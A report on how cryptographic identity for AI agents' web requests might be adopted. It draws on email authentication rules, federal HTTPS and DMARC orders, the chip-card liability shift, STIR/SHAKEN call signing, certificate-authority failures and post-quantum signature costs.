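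That reply works for checking signatures but not for lists of approved agents. A site that Let's Encrypt turned away could usually apply to another certificate authority, but an agent that Cloudflare turns away can't switch to another intermediary, because the shop chose Cloudflare.

Agent Community accepts that signing each request is the right long-term approach. It calls for neutral directories of agents and signature checks that don't depend on one company. Web Bot Auth already allows some of this, since a website can check signatures without Cloudflare. An intermediary could also tell each shop who signed a request and let the shop decide whom to admit. Most shops would probably keep the intermediary's default admission rule, so small operators would still depend heavily on what that rule was.

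## What mandates changed

Defaults work on people who don't mind a change or don't notice it. An operator that expects to lose by signing its agents' requests is harder to persuade, and someone may have to penalize it for refusing. A dominant company can refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't comply, a government can pass a law, and a payment network can hold late adopters liable for fraud losses.

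Each row below uses its own measure, so the percentages show change within a row and can't rank one mandate against another.

| Mandate | Adoption before | Requirement | Adoption afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Yahoo's email rules, February 2024 | 27% of large email domains had a DMARC record in 2023 | SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record for bulk senders | 48% in 2025 |
| US order on HTTPS, June 2015 | About 31% of federal domains | HTTPS on all public federal sites by the end of 2016 | Nearly three quarters at the deadline |
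| US order on DMARC, October 2017 | About a fifth of federal domains had a record | The strictest DMARC policy within a year | About three quarters had the strictest policy at the deadline |
| Card-fraud liability, October 2015 | Under 10% of US shops took chip cards | None, but shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud | 39% at the end of 2016, 68% at the end of 2018 |
| Call signing, June 2021 | Phone companies had barely begun | Signatures on calls over internet-based phone networks | 43% of calls arrived signed around the start of 2025, 55% in August 2026 |

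### Email rules from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft

Anyone can write somebody else's address in the "From" line of an email. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the recipient checks with a key from the domain name system. In a DMARC record, the owner tells recipients whether to deliver mail that passes neither check for that domain, treat it as spam, or reject it.

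In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need SPF, DKIM and DMARC from the following February. Google applied this to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. It first returned temporary errors for some of the mail that broke the rules, then started rejecting a share of it in April 2024. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer addresses, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, in May 2025.

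Senders had no reason to wait for one another to authenticate their email, because a shop whose receipts don't reach Gmail hears from its customers the same day. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. EasyDMARC, which sells email authentication services, found that the share of 1.8 million large email domains with DMARC records rose from 27.2% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025.

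Most senders did the minimum, though. The rules let them publish a DMARC record requesting that recipients deliver forged mail anyway, and only 7.7% of the domains in EasyDMARC's 2025 count had a record requesting that recipients reject it.

Google and Yahoo also anticipated that spammers would buy domains and authenticate the mail they sent from them, so they require bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. A retailer that sends 100,000 messages a day to Gmail users would reach that limit at 300 complaints a day. Authentication makes this rule workable, because Gmail can fairly hold complaints against a domain only if other people can't easily send mail in its name.

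### Orders to US federal agencies

In June 2015, the White House budget office gave federal agencies until the end of 2016 to put all their public websites on HTTPS. The share of federal domains that supported HTTPS rose from about 31% to nearly three quarters. Other sites were also adopting it, partly under pressure from browser makers, but much more slowly.

The Department of Homeland Security followed with an order on email in October 2017. Agencies had 90 days to publish a DMARC record and a year to set it to reject forged mail. About three quarters of federal domains had a reject policy by the one-year deadline. Google and Yahoo required less of far more senders, and their requirements had less effect.

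It helped that anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record, so the department could check for itself whether an agency had complied. The orders also covered only about a thousand domains, whose owners all answered to the same government. A similar order could get federal agencies to sign their own AI agents' requests fairly quickly, but it wouldn't directly affect how a shopping agent identifies itself to a shop.

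### Making the slower side pay for card fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip computes a new code for each purchase with a secret key that stays on the card. Moving from stripes to chips resembles replacing an agent's bearer token with a signing key.

Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually absorbed the loss when somebody used a counterfeit of it in a US shop. The card networks then moved that loss to whichever side had the older technology. The shop paid if it could only read the stripe and the bank had issued a chip card, but the bank still paid if it hadn't issued one. Neither side had to upgrade, but each could now save money by doing so even if the other was late.

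How much a shop could save by upgrading to chip cards depended on how much counterfeit fraud it had. If a terminal cost $500, an electronics shop that would otherwise pay for $2,000 of counterfeit fraud a year would recover the cost in three months, while a bakery with $20 of fraud a year would need 25 years. Visa counted 392,000 US shops that took chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million, or 68% of all shops, at the end of 2018. By then, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had upgraded. The card networks gave petrol stations until April 2021 to upgrade because replacing card readers in pumps was expensive.

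Some of the fraud seems to have moved from in-person to remote payments. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, which includes online purchases, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. People were also buying more online, so the chip can't account for all of that rise. But a thief could still type a stolen card number into a website, where the chip made no difference. Similarly, a scammer whose unsigned agent is turned away could have it pose as a human customer.

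### How a phone call is signed and graded

Caller authentication is the closest match to agent identity. Phone companies sign calls on behalf of customers, the calls cross other companies' networks, and the receiving company decides what to do with them. Scammers also have a strong reason to get around the system.

For years, callers could display any number they liked, including a bank's. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, estimated that robocalls cost the country $13.5 billion in 2020 in fraud, nuisance and wasted time. In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which gave phone companies until 30 June 2021 to adopt a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, wrote that the law called for "the speedy implementation" of the technology and that companies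 had been deploying it for roughly five years.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A customer makes a call, and the phone company that puts it onto the network considers what it knows about that customer.
2. The company writes a short statement containing its own name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C, and signs it.
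3. It attaches the statement, and the address of its public key, to the message that sets up the call.
4. Any companies in between pass the statement along.
5. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade in deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

| Grade | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified that the customer may use this number |
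| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the number |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad |

If an operator signed an agent's order and stated that it knew the customer and that the customer had approved the purchase, that would be equivalent to an A-level attestation. In both cases the signature proves who made the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on how carefully the signer checked.

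Phone companies also have to qualify before they can sign, which Web Bot Auth doesn't require of operators. The industry set up a governing body, STI-GA, in 2018 (STI-GA, 2026). Its administrator gives each eligible company a token, which the company takes to one of 11 approved authorities to get a certificate. Certificates expire, and the company must present its token to get a new one, so the governing body can shut it out by revoking the token. To qualify, a company needs a current form on file with the FCC, an industry company number, and in most cases an entry in the FCC's database of anti-robocall plans. These requirements are modest, but harder to meet than registering a domain.

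### Half the calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that reach its customers with a signature. That share was 42.8% for the six months to January 2025, three and a half years after the deadline (cited in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2025). It was still 42.3% in April 2026 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026*, 2026), but rose to 54.3% by July (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026*, 2026) and a record 54.8% in August (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

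The record may be slightly overstated, because the shares of calls with each grade in August add up to only 47.5%. But the same sum for October 2025 was 36.5%, so the rise appears real by either measure. Signing hardly spread for more than a year, then gained about 12 percentage points in three months, so a smooth curve drawn through a few early figures for agents could mislead.

Signatures were far more common on traffic between large carriers than on traffic between small ones. TNS, which sells call-analysis services, found that 85% of the traffic between seven large US carriers carried a signature in both 2023 (TNS, 2024) and 2025 (TNS, 2026). For traffic between smaller companies, the share in 2025 was 17.5% (TNS, 2026). Signing among the smaller companies had fallen by nearly 25% in 2024 (TNS, 2025).

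Signing by the large carriers helped their own customers most. In 2023, only 17% of the calls these carriers sent to smaller companies arrived with their signatures. Agent identity could be similarly uneven, with nearly all requests signed between the biggest operators and the sites behind big intermediaries, and very few signed elsewhere.

### Old networks and exemptions

Most of the missing signatures are missing because many phone companies still use equipment that predates internet telephony and cannot carry them. One old link anywhere along the route removes the signature, even if every other company has installed new equipment. If a call crosses three networks and each preserves the signature 85% of the time, the signature survives only 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

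Congress gave the old equipment an open-ended delay, until someone had developed a "reasonably available" way to authenticate calls on it. In the meantime, a company had to either upgrade or show that it was taking part in industry efforts to find a solution. Taking part is much cheaper than upgrading. In April 2025, nearly four years after the main deadline, the FCC was still asking whether any available solution was good enough to require.

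Other companies had exemptions too. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) goes through them:

- Companies with 100,000 or fewer phone lines originally had until June 2023. The FCC moved the date forward by a year for those without their own network facilities, because it found that they were likely to be the source of illegal robocalls.
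- Small companies that place calls by satellite are still exempt.
- Companies that can't get a token are still exempt. In the FCC's review, 105 companies' filings claimed this, about 1% of the total, and many didn't fully explain why.
- Companies that don't control the necessary equipment, such as many resellers, never had to sign at all.

Each of these made sense for an honest small business. But exempting small companies to spare them the expense may also exempt the companies that scammers prefer, as the FCC discovered with small resellers. Small agent operators and hobbyists who run agents on their laptops would have an equally good case for an exemption.

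Some companies may also be using the old networks on purpose. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that companies which sign calls are sending them over old links to "launder their identity", so that nobody can trace the calls back to them. TNS (2025) reported in July that bad actors were increasingly exploiting smaller carriers that hadn't finished upgrading. According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, when the FCC asked the industry how well the system was working, eight of the responses blamed old links and five blamed undeserved A grades.

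### Robocalls with an A grade

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls that used a deepfake of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 of these calls, all with A-level attestation. The caller ID numbers were spoofed, but Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it had a right to.

Lingo was not unusual. The FCC collected figures from several companies and trade groups:

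- Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, reported that 48% of illegal calls carried an A.
- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half had an A or a B.
- TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which can't deserve an A. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of theirs, and smaller ones to 57%.

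On average, the grades still help distinguish robocalls from other calls. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-graded ones. But the average includes millions of calls from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. A scammer can look for a phone company that gives every caller an A. Among the ten companies whose signed traffic had the highest proportion of robocalls, 71% of calls had an A.

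The companies that assign the grades have little reason to be strict. "Originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity," Numeracle told the FCC. The technical standard leaves each company to decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, on the theory that a careless company will damage its reputation. This deters carelessness only if other companies stop accepting calls from those with bad reputations.

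Mandates often didn't change how phone companies behaved. The National Consumer Law Center described the case of SK Teleco, a phone company to which investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls. The companies that carried its traffic heard about each trace but kept carrying the calls. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that tracks robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Stopping the calls was therefore harder than finding their source, because the companies further along the route were earning money from them and nobody made those companies stop.

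Honest companies also give wrong grades, because they may not know enough to give the right one. A business can rent its phone number from one company and place calls through another, which can't easily tell whether the number belongs to the business. A business can also buy its service from a reseller, in which case the company signing the call knows only the reseller. An agent that works through a rented remote browser creates a similar problem for a shop. One remedy in the FCC's proposal is a "delegate certificate". The company that assigned the number gives the customer a certificate for it, which the customer shows to whichever company places the call.

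Under the other proposals, from May 2026, phone companies would have to collect detailed information about any company that sends them calls, including its owners and any investigations in the past five years, and take effective measures to stop it from sending illegal calls. The FCC would also prohibit phone companies from deliberately giving calls the wrong grade and from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. The new vetting rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC published them in final form.

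Congress required phone companies to sign calls starting in June 2021. Five years later, the regulator was still only proposing that they refuse unsigned calls, the step that would raise the share of companies that enforce signing.

Meanwhile, the FCC began cutting off more companies. STI-GA says many companies gained or lost the right to sign in 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders. In October 2026, the FCC ordered phone companies to block all traffic from Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls and hadn't fixed its FCC paperwork, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*. In November, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*). Americans were still getting billions of illegal robocalls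 a month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

Gmail avoided some of this trouble because it controls the inbox. It can count complaints against each sender and stop delivering that sender's mail, and it earns nothing from senders for delivery. An intermediary that checks agents' signatures for websites is in a similar position as long as the websites are its only customers. If it also charges the agents' operators for admission, it becomes more like the phone companies that carried SK Teleco's calls.

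### Europe's wallet deadline

The European Union is testing whether a legal deadline can produce digital identity on time. Every member state must offer its residents at least one digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents and proves facts from them. The app identifies people and businesses, not AI agents, but it could one day help a shop confirm who an agent's principal is.

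By law, EU digital identity wallets are due 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, Estonia's information system authority. Those rules took effect on 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026.

A Council of the EU document assessed 42 recommendations on digital policy and found "significant progress" on only one, the wallet, which it said every member state was developing. But Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI wallet be ready in 2026?* reported that by December 2025, the Netherlands had signalled that it would probably be late, Malta expected a wallet that wasn't fully functional, and Bulgaria hadn't begun work on a state wallet.

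Tests of whether the wallets worked together were also discouraging. In spring 2026 results, 74% of tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of tests against the EU's reference software did. Fewer than a quarter of member states had brought a working wallet app, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026).

In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet. On 2 December, Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that Latvia expected its wallet in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). Ozols may have been applying a stricter standard than Euronews, since the European Commission was still working on the requirements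 for certifying wallets and a country can hardly finish certification before those are complete.

The US agencies that moved their websites to HTTPS in 2016 had a finished protocol and free software. The European governments were given a deadline first and had to work out much of the system afterwards. A law requiring AI agents to sign requests by, say, 2028 would risk the same delay if it passed before the IETF finished Web Bot Auth.

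Residents can choose whether to have a wallet, so launching the wallets won't mean that people use them. Many medium and large organisations, especially in regulated sectors, will have to accept them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Seismic shift in identity-verification incoming* puts their deadline in 2027. If governments launch late, those organisations will have less time to test against real wallets.

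### Rules that already apply to agents

Some binding rules already cover what agents do, but none of those below obliges an operator to sign its agents' web requests.

| Rule or programme | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Voluntary at its launch in October 2025 | Participating agents sign their requests to shops |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Voluntary at its launch in April 2025 | Participating agents register and pay with tokens made for that agent |
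| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | No | Comments on a possible project |
| US intelligence official's call for agent IDs | No | A common identity system across agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, on AI providers | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| EU payment services law | Yes, on banks and payment companies | Strong authentication of the payer for most online payments |
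| US call-signing rules | Yes, on phone companies | A signature on calls, including those an AI agent makes |

The card networks are best placed to turn a voluntary programme into a mandate, because nearly every shop has already agreed by contract to follow their rules. Visa developed its protocol with Cloudflare, using the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth, so a shop that checks one could adapt its software to check the other. At launch, neither Visa nor Mastercard required shops to refuse agents outside its programme.

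Card networks couldn't simply repeat the 2015 liability shift, because online shops in the US already bear most of the losses from stolen cards. The networks could instead take over the losses on orders from agents whose signatures a shop had checked. If a shop lost $400 a year to fraud in signed agents' orders and checking signatures cost $100, it would check them. It would still have no new reason to turn away unsigned agents, so the share of shops that check signatures would rise much more than the share that refuse unsigned agents.

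Card networks have long made shops a similar offer, relieving them of fraud losses if they use 3-D Secure, in which the bank checks the cardholder during an online purchase. Many US shops avoided it anyway because some customers abandoned their purchases at the extra step. European shops use it much more because EU law requires banks to authenticate most online payers. An agent can sign a request without interrupting its user, which removes the US shops' objection, but a shop may still prefer a little fraud to lost orders.

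US officials have called for more than federal rules require. Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the intelligence agencies, said in August 2026 that agents need a common identity system and that the government doesn't yet have one. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in working systems that autumn. The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues set no requirements.

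Guidance like NIST's can become binding through procurement. NIST wrote security controls for companies that handle sensitive government information, and the Defense Department then used its contracts to require them by the end of 2017. For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance. The department found this unreliable and began phasing in outside assessments in November 2025. A contract term on agent identity could reach large software suppliers in the same way, and they might then offer the same features to private customers. Such a term would probably cover agents working inside government systems long before it covered agents on the open web.

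The European rules apply to more companies but require something different. A provider can comply with Article 50 by having its chatbot tell the user that it is an AI system, which gives a shop that receives an order from an agent nothing to check. The payment rules protect the cardholder's bank account and don't require anyone to name the agent.

US phone rules come closest to a signing mandate for agents, though they weren't written for them. If an AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the agent's phone company generally has to sign the call. The signature identifies that phone company and includes a grade for how much it knows about its customer. The restaurant's phone company can't tell from the signature whether a person or an agent is calling, or which company runs the agent. The FCC also ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on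 robocalls, so many calls that use them need the recipient's consent.

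## What happens when certificate authorities or algorithms fail

The phone industry can stop a company from signing calls by revoking its token. Browser makers have a similar power over certificate authorities (CAs), and their record shows how long it takes to repair trust after an issuer fails.

A browser accepts a certificate for any website from any certificate authority (CA) it trusts, so one careless CA endangers every site, even those that have never dealt with it. Once someone notices that a CA has issued a bad certificate or mishandled a key, the CA usually revokes the certificate, browser makers stop trusting the CA, and its customers move to another one.

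### Four failures

| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Symantec, 2017–2018 | Entrust, 2024 | eMudhra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | An intruder issued certificates | Partner companies issued certificates without proper checks | Certificates lacked a required field | The CA generated guessable keys |
| Scale | At least 531 false certificates | 127 certificates by Symantec's count, at least 30,000 by Google's | About 26,000 certificates | Eight CA keys |
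| Delay before public detection | 7 weeks | About 6 months | About 6 months | 18 months |
| From detection until Chrome stopped trusting the CA | Days | 21 months for the last certificates | 8 months, for new certificates only | Hours for the eight keys, a month for other new certificates |

In July 2011 an intruder on the network of DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, issued false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed the break-in nine days later and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell browser makers. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. A Gmail user there noticed when Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs that Google used, showed a warning. The main browser makers announced within days that they would stop trusting DigiNotar, which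 was bankrupt by 20 September. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week because Dutch government sites depended on DigiNotar's certificates.

Symantec was far too large for that treatment, having issued more than 30% of all valid web certificates as of 2015. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, reported improper Symantec certificates, some of them six months old. Google and Symantec then argued for months about how many others were suspect. Under the final plan, DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business and Chrome stopped trusting the old certificates in two steps, ending in October 2018. Mozilla postponed its last step that month because more than 1% of the top million sites still hadn't replaced their certificates.

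Entrust issued certificates that lacked a link to the company's policies. The fault was trivial and nobody used the certificates in an attack, but Entrust kept issuing them after learning of the problem and at first declined to revoke them. In June 2024, after several years of similar lapses, Google decided it could no longer rely on Entrust's promises. It refused only certificates issued after 11 November and accepted earlier ones until they expired, so customers could change CAs at their next renewal.

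The most serious recent case is eMudhra, an Indian CA. A CA normally keeps its main key offline and uses it to certify "intermediate" keys, which do the daily signing. In April 2025, eMudhra created eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). Anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. This took under a second, according to Markovic's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). For eighteen months, anyone who did this could have issued a certificate for any website.

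A researcher reported the keys to Google at 18:05 UTC on Saturday, 17 October 2026 (Google, *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026). Mozilla received a report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59 (Jackson, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*). Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

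The next steps took longer. eMudhra initially estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need to move, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). It announced it was leaving the business but didn't convince Google that its other keys were safe. Chrome therefore removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates and limited the other to certificates issued on or before 16 November.

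Browser makers can now block a dangerous key within hours, but noticing one is no faster than before. Removing a whole CA still takes as long as its customers need, and a CA with enough customers gets more time. This matters for agents because a few operators may produce most of the signed traffic. If one of them lost control of its keys, a shop might hesitate to refuse its agents for even a day.

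### Public logs of certificates

Ayer could find Symantec's bad certificates because they were in public logs. After DigiNotar, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, which makes it hard to issue a certificate in secret. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft of it to several independent logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the time, promising to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
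3. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate.
4. The browser checks for receipts from at least two logs and refuses the certificate if they are missing.
5. Site owners, or services working for them, read the logs and look for certificates that they didn't request.

Logs must not delete or alter entries. To make such changes detectable, a log combines its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it signs. Changing any certificate would change this last hash. To prove that a certificate is in the tree, the log supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. A tree of a billion certificates has 30 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof takes 960 bytes.

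The IETF published the Certificate Transparency design in June 2013, but most certificates didn't need log receipts until Chrome required them for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Let's Encrypt had started including them in its certificates a month earlier. If a CA had ignored the requirement, its new certificates would have produced a full-page warning in the most popular browser. Older certificates could last no more than 39 months, so by mid-2021 practically all web certificates had been logged, and site owners hadn't had to do anything.

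In October 2026, the logs made it possible to rule out attacks using forged certificates from compromised eMudhra keys on users of Chrome, Edge, Safari or Firefox. These browsers would have accepted such a certificate only with receipts, which require a public log entry. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the logs held no entries from those keys for the period.

There is no such evidence about other software, because much of it doesn't require receipts. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists the developer tools that needed an update, including Python's certificate bundle, Node.js, Go and curl. Agents run on these tools, as do many of the programs that would check their signatures. Suppose a shop's server uses an outdated Python program to fetch the key directory of assistant.example. An attacker who could divert that connection, for instance with a false route, could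 present a forged certificate and supply their own key. The shop would then accept the attacker's agent as assistant.example's for as long as it kept that directory. Web Bot Auth relies on the web's CAs, but shops that check signatures don't automatically get the protections that browsers have added.

### Revocation

When a CA revokes a certificate, it publishes the revocation, but software that receives the certificate has to check for it. For years, browsers could ask the CA about each certificate as they connected. If no answer came, they generally connected anyway, because otherwise an outage at the CA would have blocked all its customers' sites. An attacker who could impersonate a site could usually block the request too, so the check failed in the situation it was meant for.

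Chrome stopped making most of these live revocation checks in 2012. Browser makers now collect the important revocations and send them to users' browsers, which is how Mozilla could block eMudhra's keys without anyone restarting Firefox. Most other software has no such channel. Jackson advised its maintainers to block the eight intermediates if they could, and otherwise to consider removing the roots above them, although this also cuts off legitimate sites. Mozilla itself removed the roots from the list it shares with other software.

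Web Bot Auth has no channel for warning websites about a stolen key, so a website that checks agents' signatures is more like this other software than like Firefox.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

A certificate that expires soon needs revocation less. In April 2025 CAs and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime in steps.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year for 1,000 certificates |
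|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 917 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 1,825 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 7,766 |

Under the same agreement, the time a CA may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain falls to 10 days by 2029. An administrator could perhaps handle 917 renewals by hand, but not 7,766. When the delivery company UPS moved to automation, it also found that some systems had public certificates only because those were the easiest to request. That account comes from SiliconANGLE's *DigiCert tackles AI’s trust crisis with identity, automation and cryptographic governance* (2026), which covered an event sponsored by DigiCert, a CA that sells certificate automation.

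Short certificate lifetimes also speed up the removal of a CA. Entrust's last accepted certificates could stay in use for 13 months after Google's cutoff, while eMudhra's will all have expired by early June 2027, less than seven months after its own cutoff. But short lifetimes don't help if a CA's key is stolen or guessable, because the attacker can keep issuing new certificates.

Agent operators will get shorter-lived web certificates without much effort if their hosting company renews them automatically. But no root programme sets a maximum lifetime for the keys that sign their agents' requests.

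### Twelve years to retire SHA-1

Sometimes the algorithm fails rather than the CA. CAs once used the hash function SHA-1 in nearly all certificates. A CA signs a certificate's hash, so if an attacker can prepare a harmless certificate and a false one with the same hash, the CA's signature on the harmless one also works on the false one.

In 2005, researchers published a shortcut for finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash, though it still required far too much computation to carry out. A stronger replacement, SHA-256, was already available, but CAs were still allowed to issue SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015, and Chrome accepted them until January 2017. A month later, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first public example of two such files.

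Most of those twelve years passed before anyone enforced a deadline. The rest of the transition took about 28 months after Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would start showing sites with SHA-1 certificates as less secure.

Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner, explains in Unmitigated Risk's *From Chains to Trees* that one reason the transition took years longer was that payment terminals used certificates from the same CAs as websites and couldn't be upgraded to the new hash. Browser makers have since ordered CAs to keep website certificates separate from certificates that identify clients. Web Bot Auth largely follows this separation, because an operator's signing keys are different from its website's key. Old agents that can't change algorithms therefore wouldn't stop websites from changing theirs.

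### Quantum-resistant encryption came first

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods the web has relied on, including RSA and elliptic curves. NIST published replacements in 2024. Browsers need one for agreeing on a secret encryption key with a website and another for signatures, and the two have spread at very different speeds.

The blog post *Merkle Tree Certificates* reports that more than half of human traffic to Cloudflare used quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of October 2025. The share was 73% by December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, and the link from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use older methods. By contrast, *Merkle Tree Certificates* reports finding no publicly trusted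 certificate with quantum-resistant signatures in production.

Encryption was more urgent to upgrade than signatures because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key. Encryption was also easier to upgrade, because a browser update and a change at Cloudflare covered millions of sites and added little more than a kilobyte of data in each direction.

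Signatures are a bigger burden. A typical secure connection involves five signatures and two public keys. Let's Encrypt gives 64 bytes for each of these with the elliptic-curve method ECDSA P-256, which makes 448 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller NIST-approved replacements, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312:

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

Post-quantum signatures make certificates so large that some connections fail on real networks and the rest get slower, so Google doesn't plan to put them into ordinary web certificates for now. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes an alternative called Merkle Tree Certificates. The certificate authority (CA) puts a large batch of certificates into one tree and signs only the top. The browser gets that signature in advance, and the website sends a short proof that its certificate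 is in the tree. A CA can't issue a certificate outside the tree, so public logging becomes part of issuing.

*Google’s Merkle Tree (MTC) Gambit to Quantum-Proof HTTPS* (2026) says this could reduce the authentication data to as little as 736 bytes. That is exactly 23 hashes, enough for a tree of about 8 million certificates, so the figure seems to cover only the proof. The website must also send its own public key and one fresh signature, which with ML-DSA-44 would bring the total to about 4,470 bytes, still less than a third of 14,724.

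Google plans to let established log operators issue the first public certificates of this type in early 2027 and to admit other CAs from the third quarter. Let's Encrypt aims to have a production system in 2027. The IETF hasn't finished the standard, and Chrome has been testing the new certificates with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each one.

### The cost of signing every request

A browser authenticates a website once per connection, but an agent using Web Bot Auth may sign every request. Encoding the signature as text for the header makes it about a third longer. The table uses the earlier example, in which two operators sign 800,000 requests a day, and adds SLH-DSA, another NIST-approved method.

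| Method | Signature | As header text | For 800,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 64 bytes | 88 characters | 70 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 3,228 characters | 2.6 GB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 10,476 characters | 8.4 GB |

Bandwidth isn't a serious obstacle to using ML-DSA-44. Two or three gigabytes a day is very little for an operator of that size, and a web page with pictures is often hundreds of times larger than the signature. The added data matters more when an agent calls a tool with short messages, because a 1,000-byte request would grow to more than four times its size.

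Header limits could cause more trouble. Common web servers reject a header line longer than about 8,000 bytes unless the administrator changes the setting. A single SLH-DSA signature exceeds that limit, but two ML-DSA-44 signatures just fit, which matters when a remote browser adds its signature to the agent's.

Merkle trees can't shrink these signatures, because a CA can prepare a batch of certificates in advance but an agent can't sign requests it hasn't made yet. Reusing one signature for several minutes would save data, because repeated headers compress well, but it would make replay easier. An agent could also sign once at the start of a visit and then receive a short-lived pass from the site, much as in the anonymous scheme. Either approach would change how sites check requests, so it would be easier to choose between them before millions of sites have installed the current version.

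### The December 2026 warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. Anthropic (2026) doesn't name the affected algorithms, but says that the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, that they aren't an immediate threat to the public, and that they don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Both companies are withholding their methods, and both have moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

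Other organizations sped up their plans at about the same time. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and replace them faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

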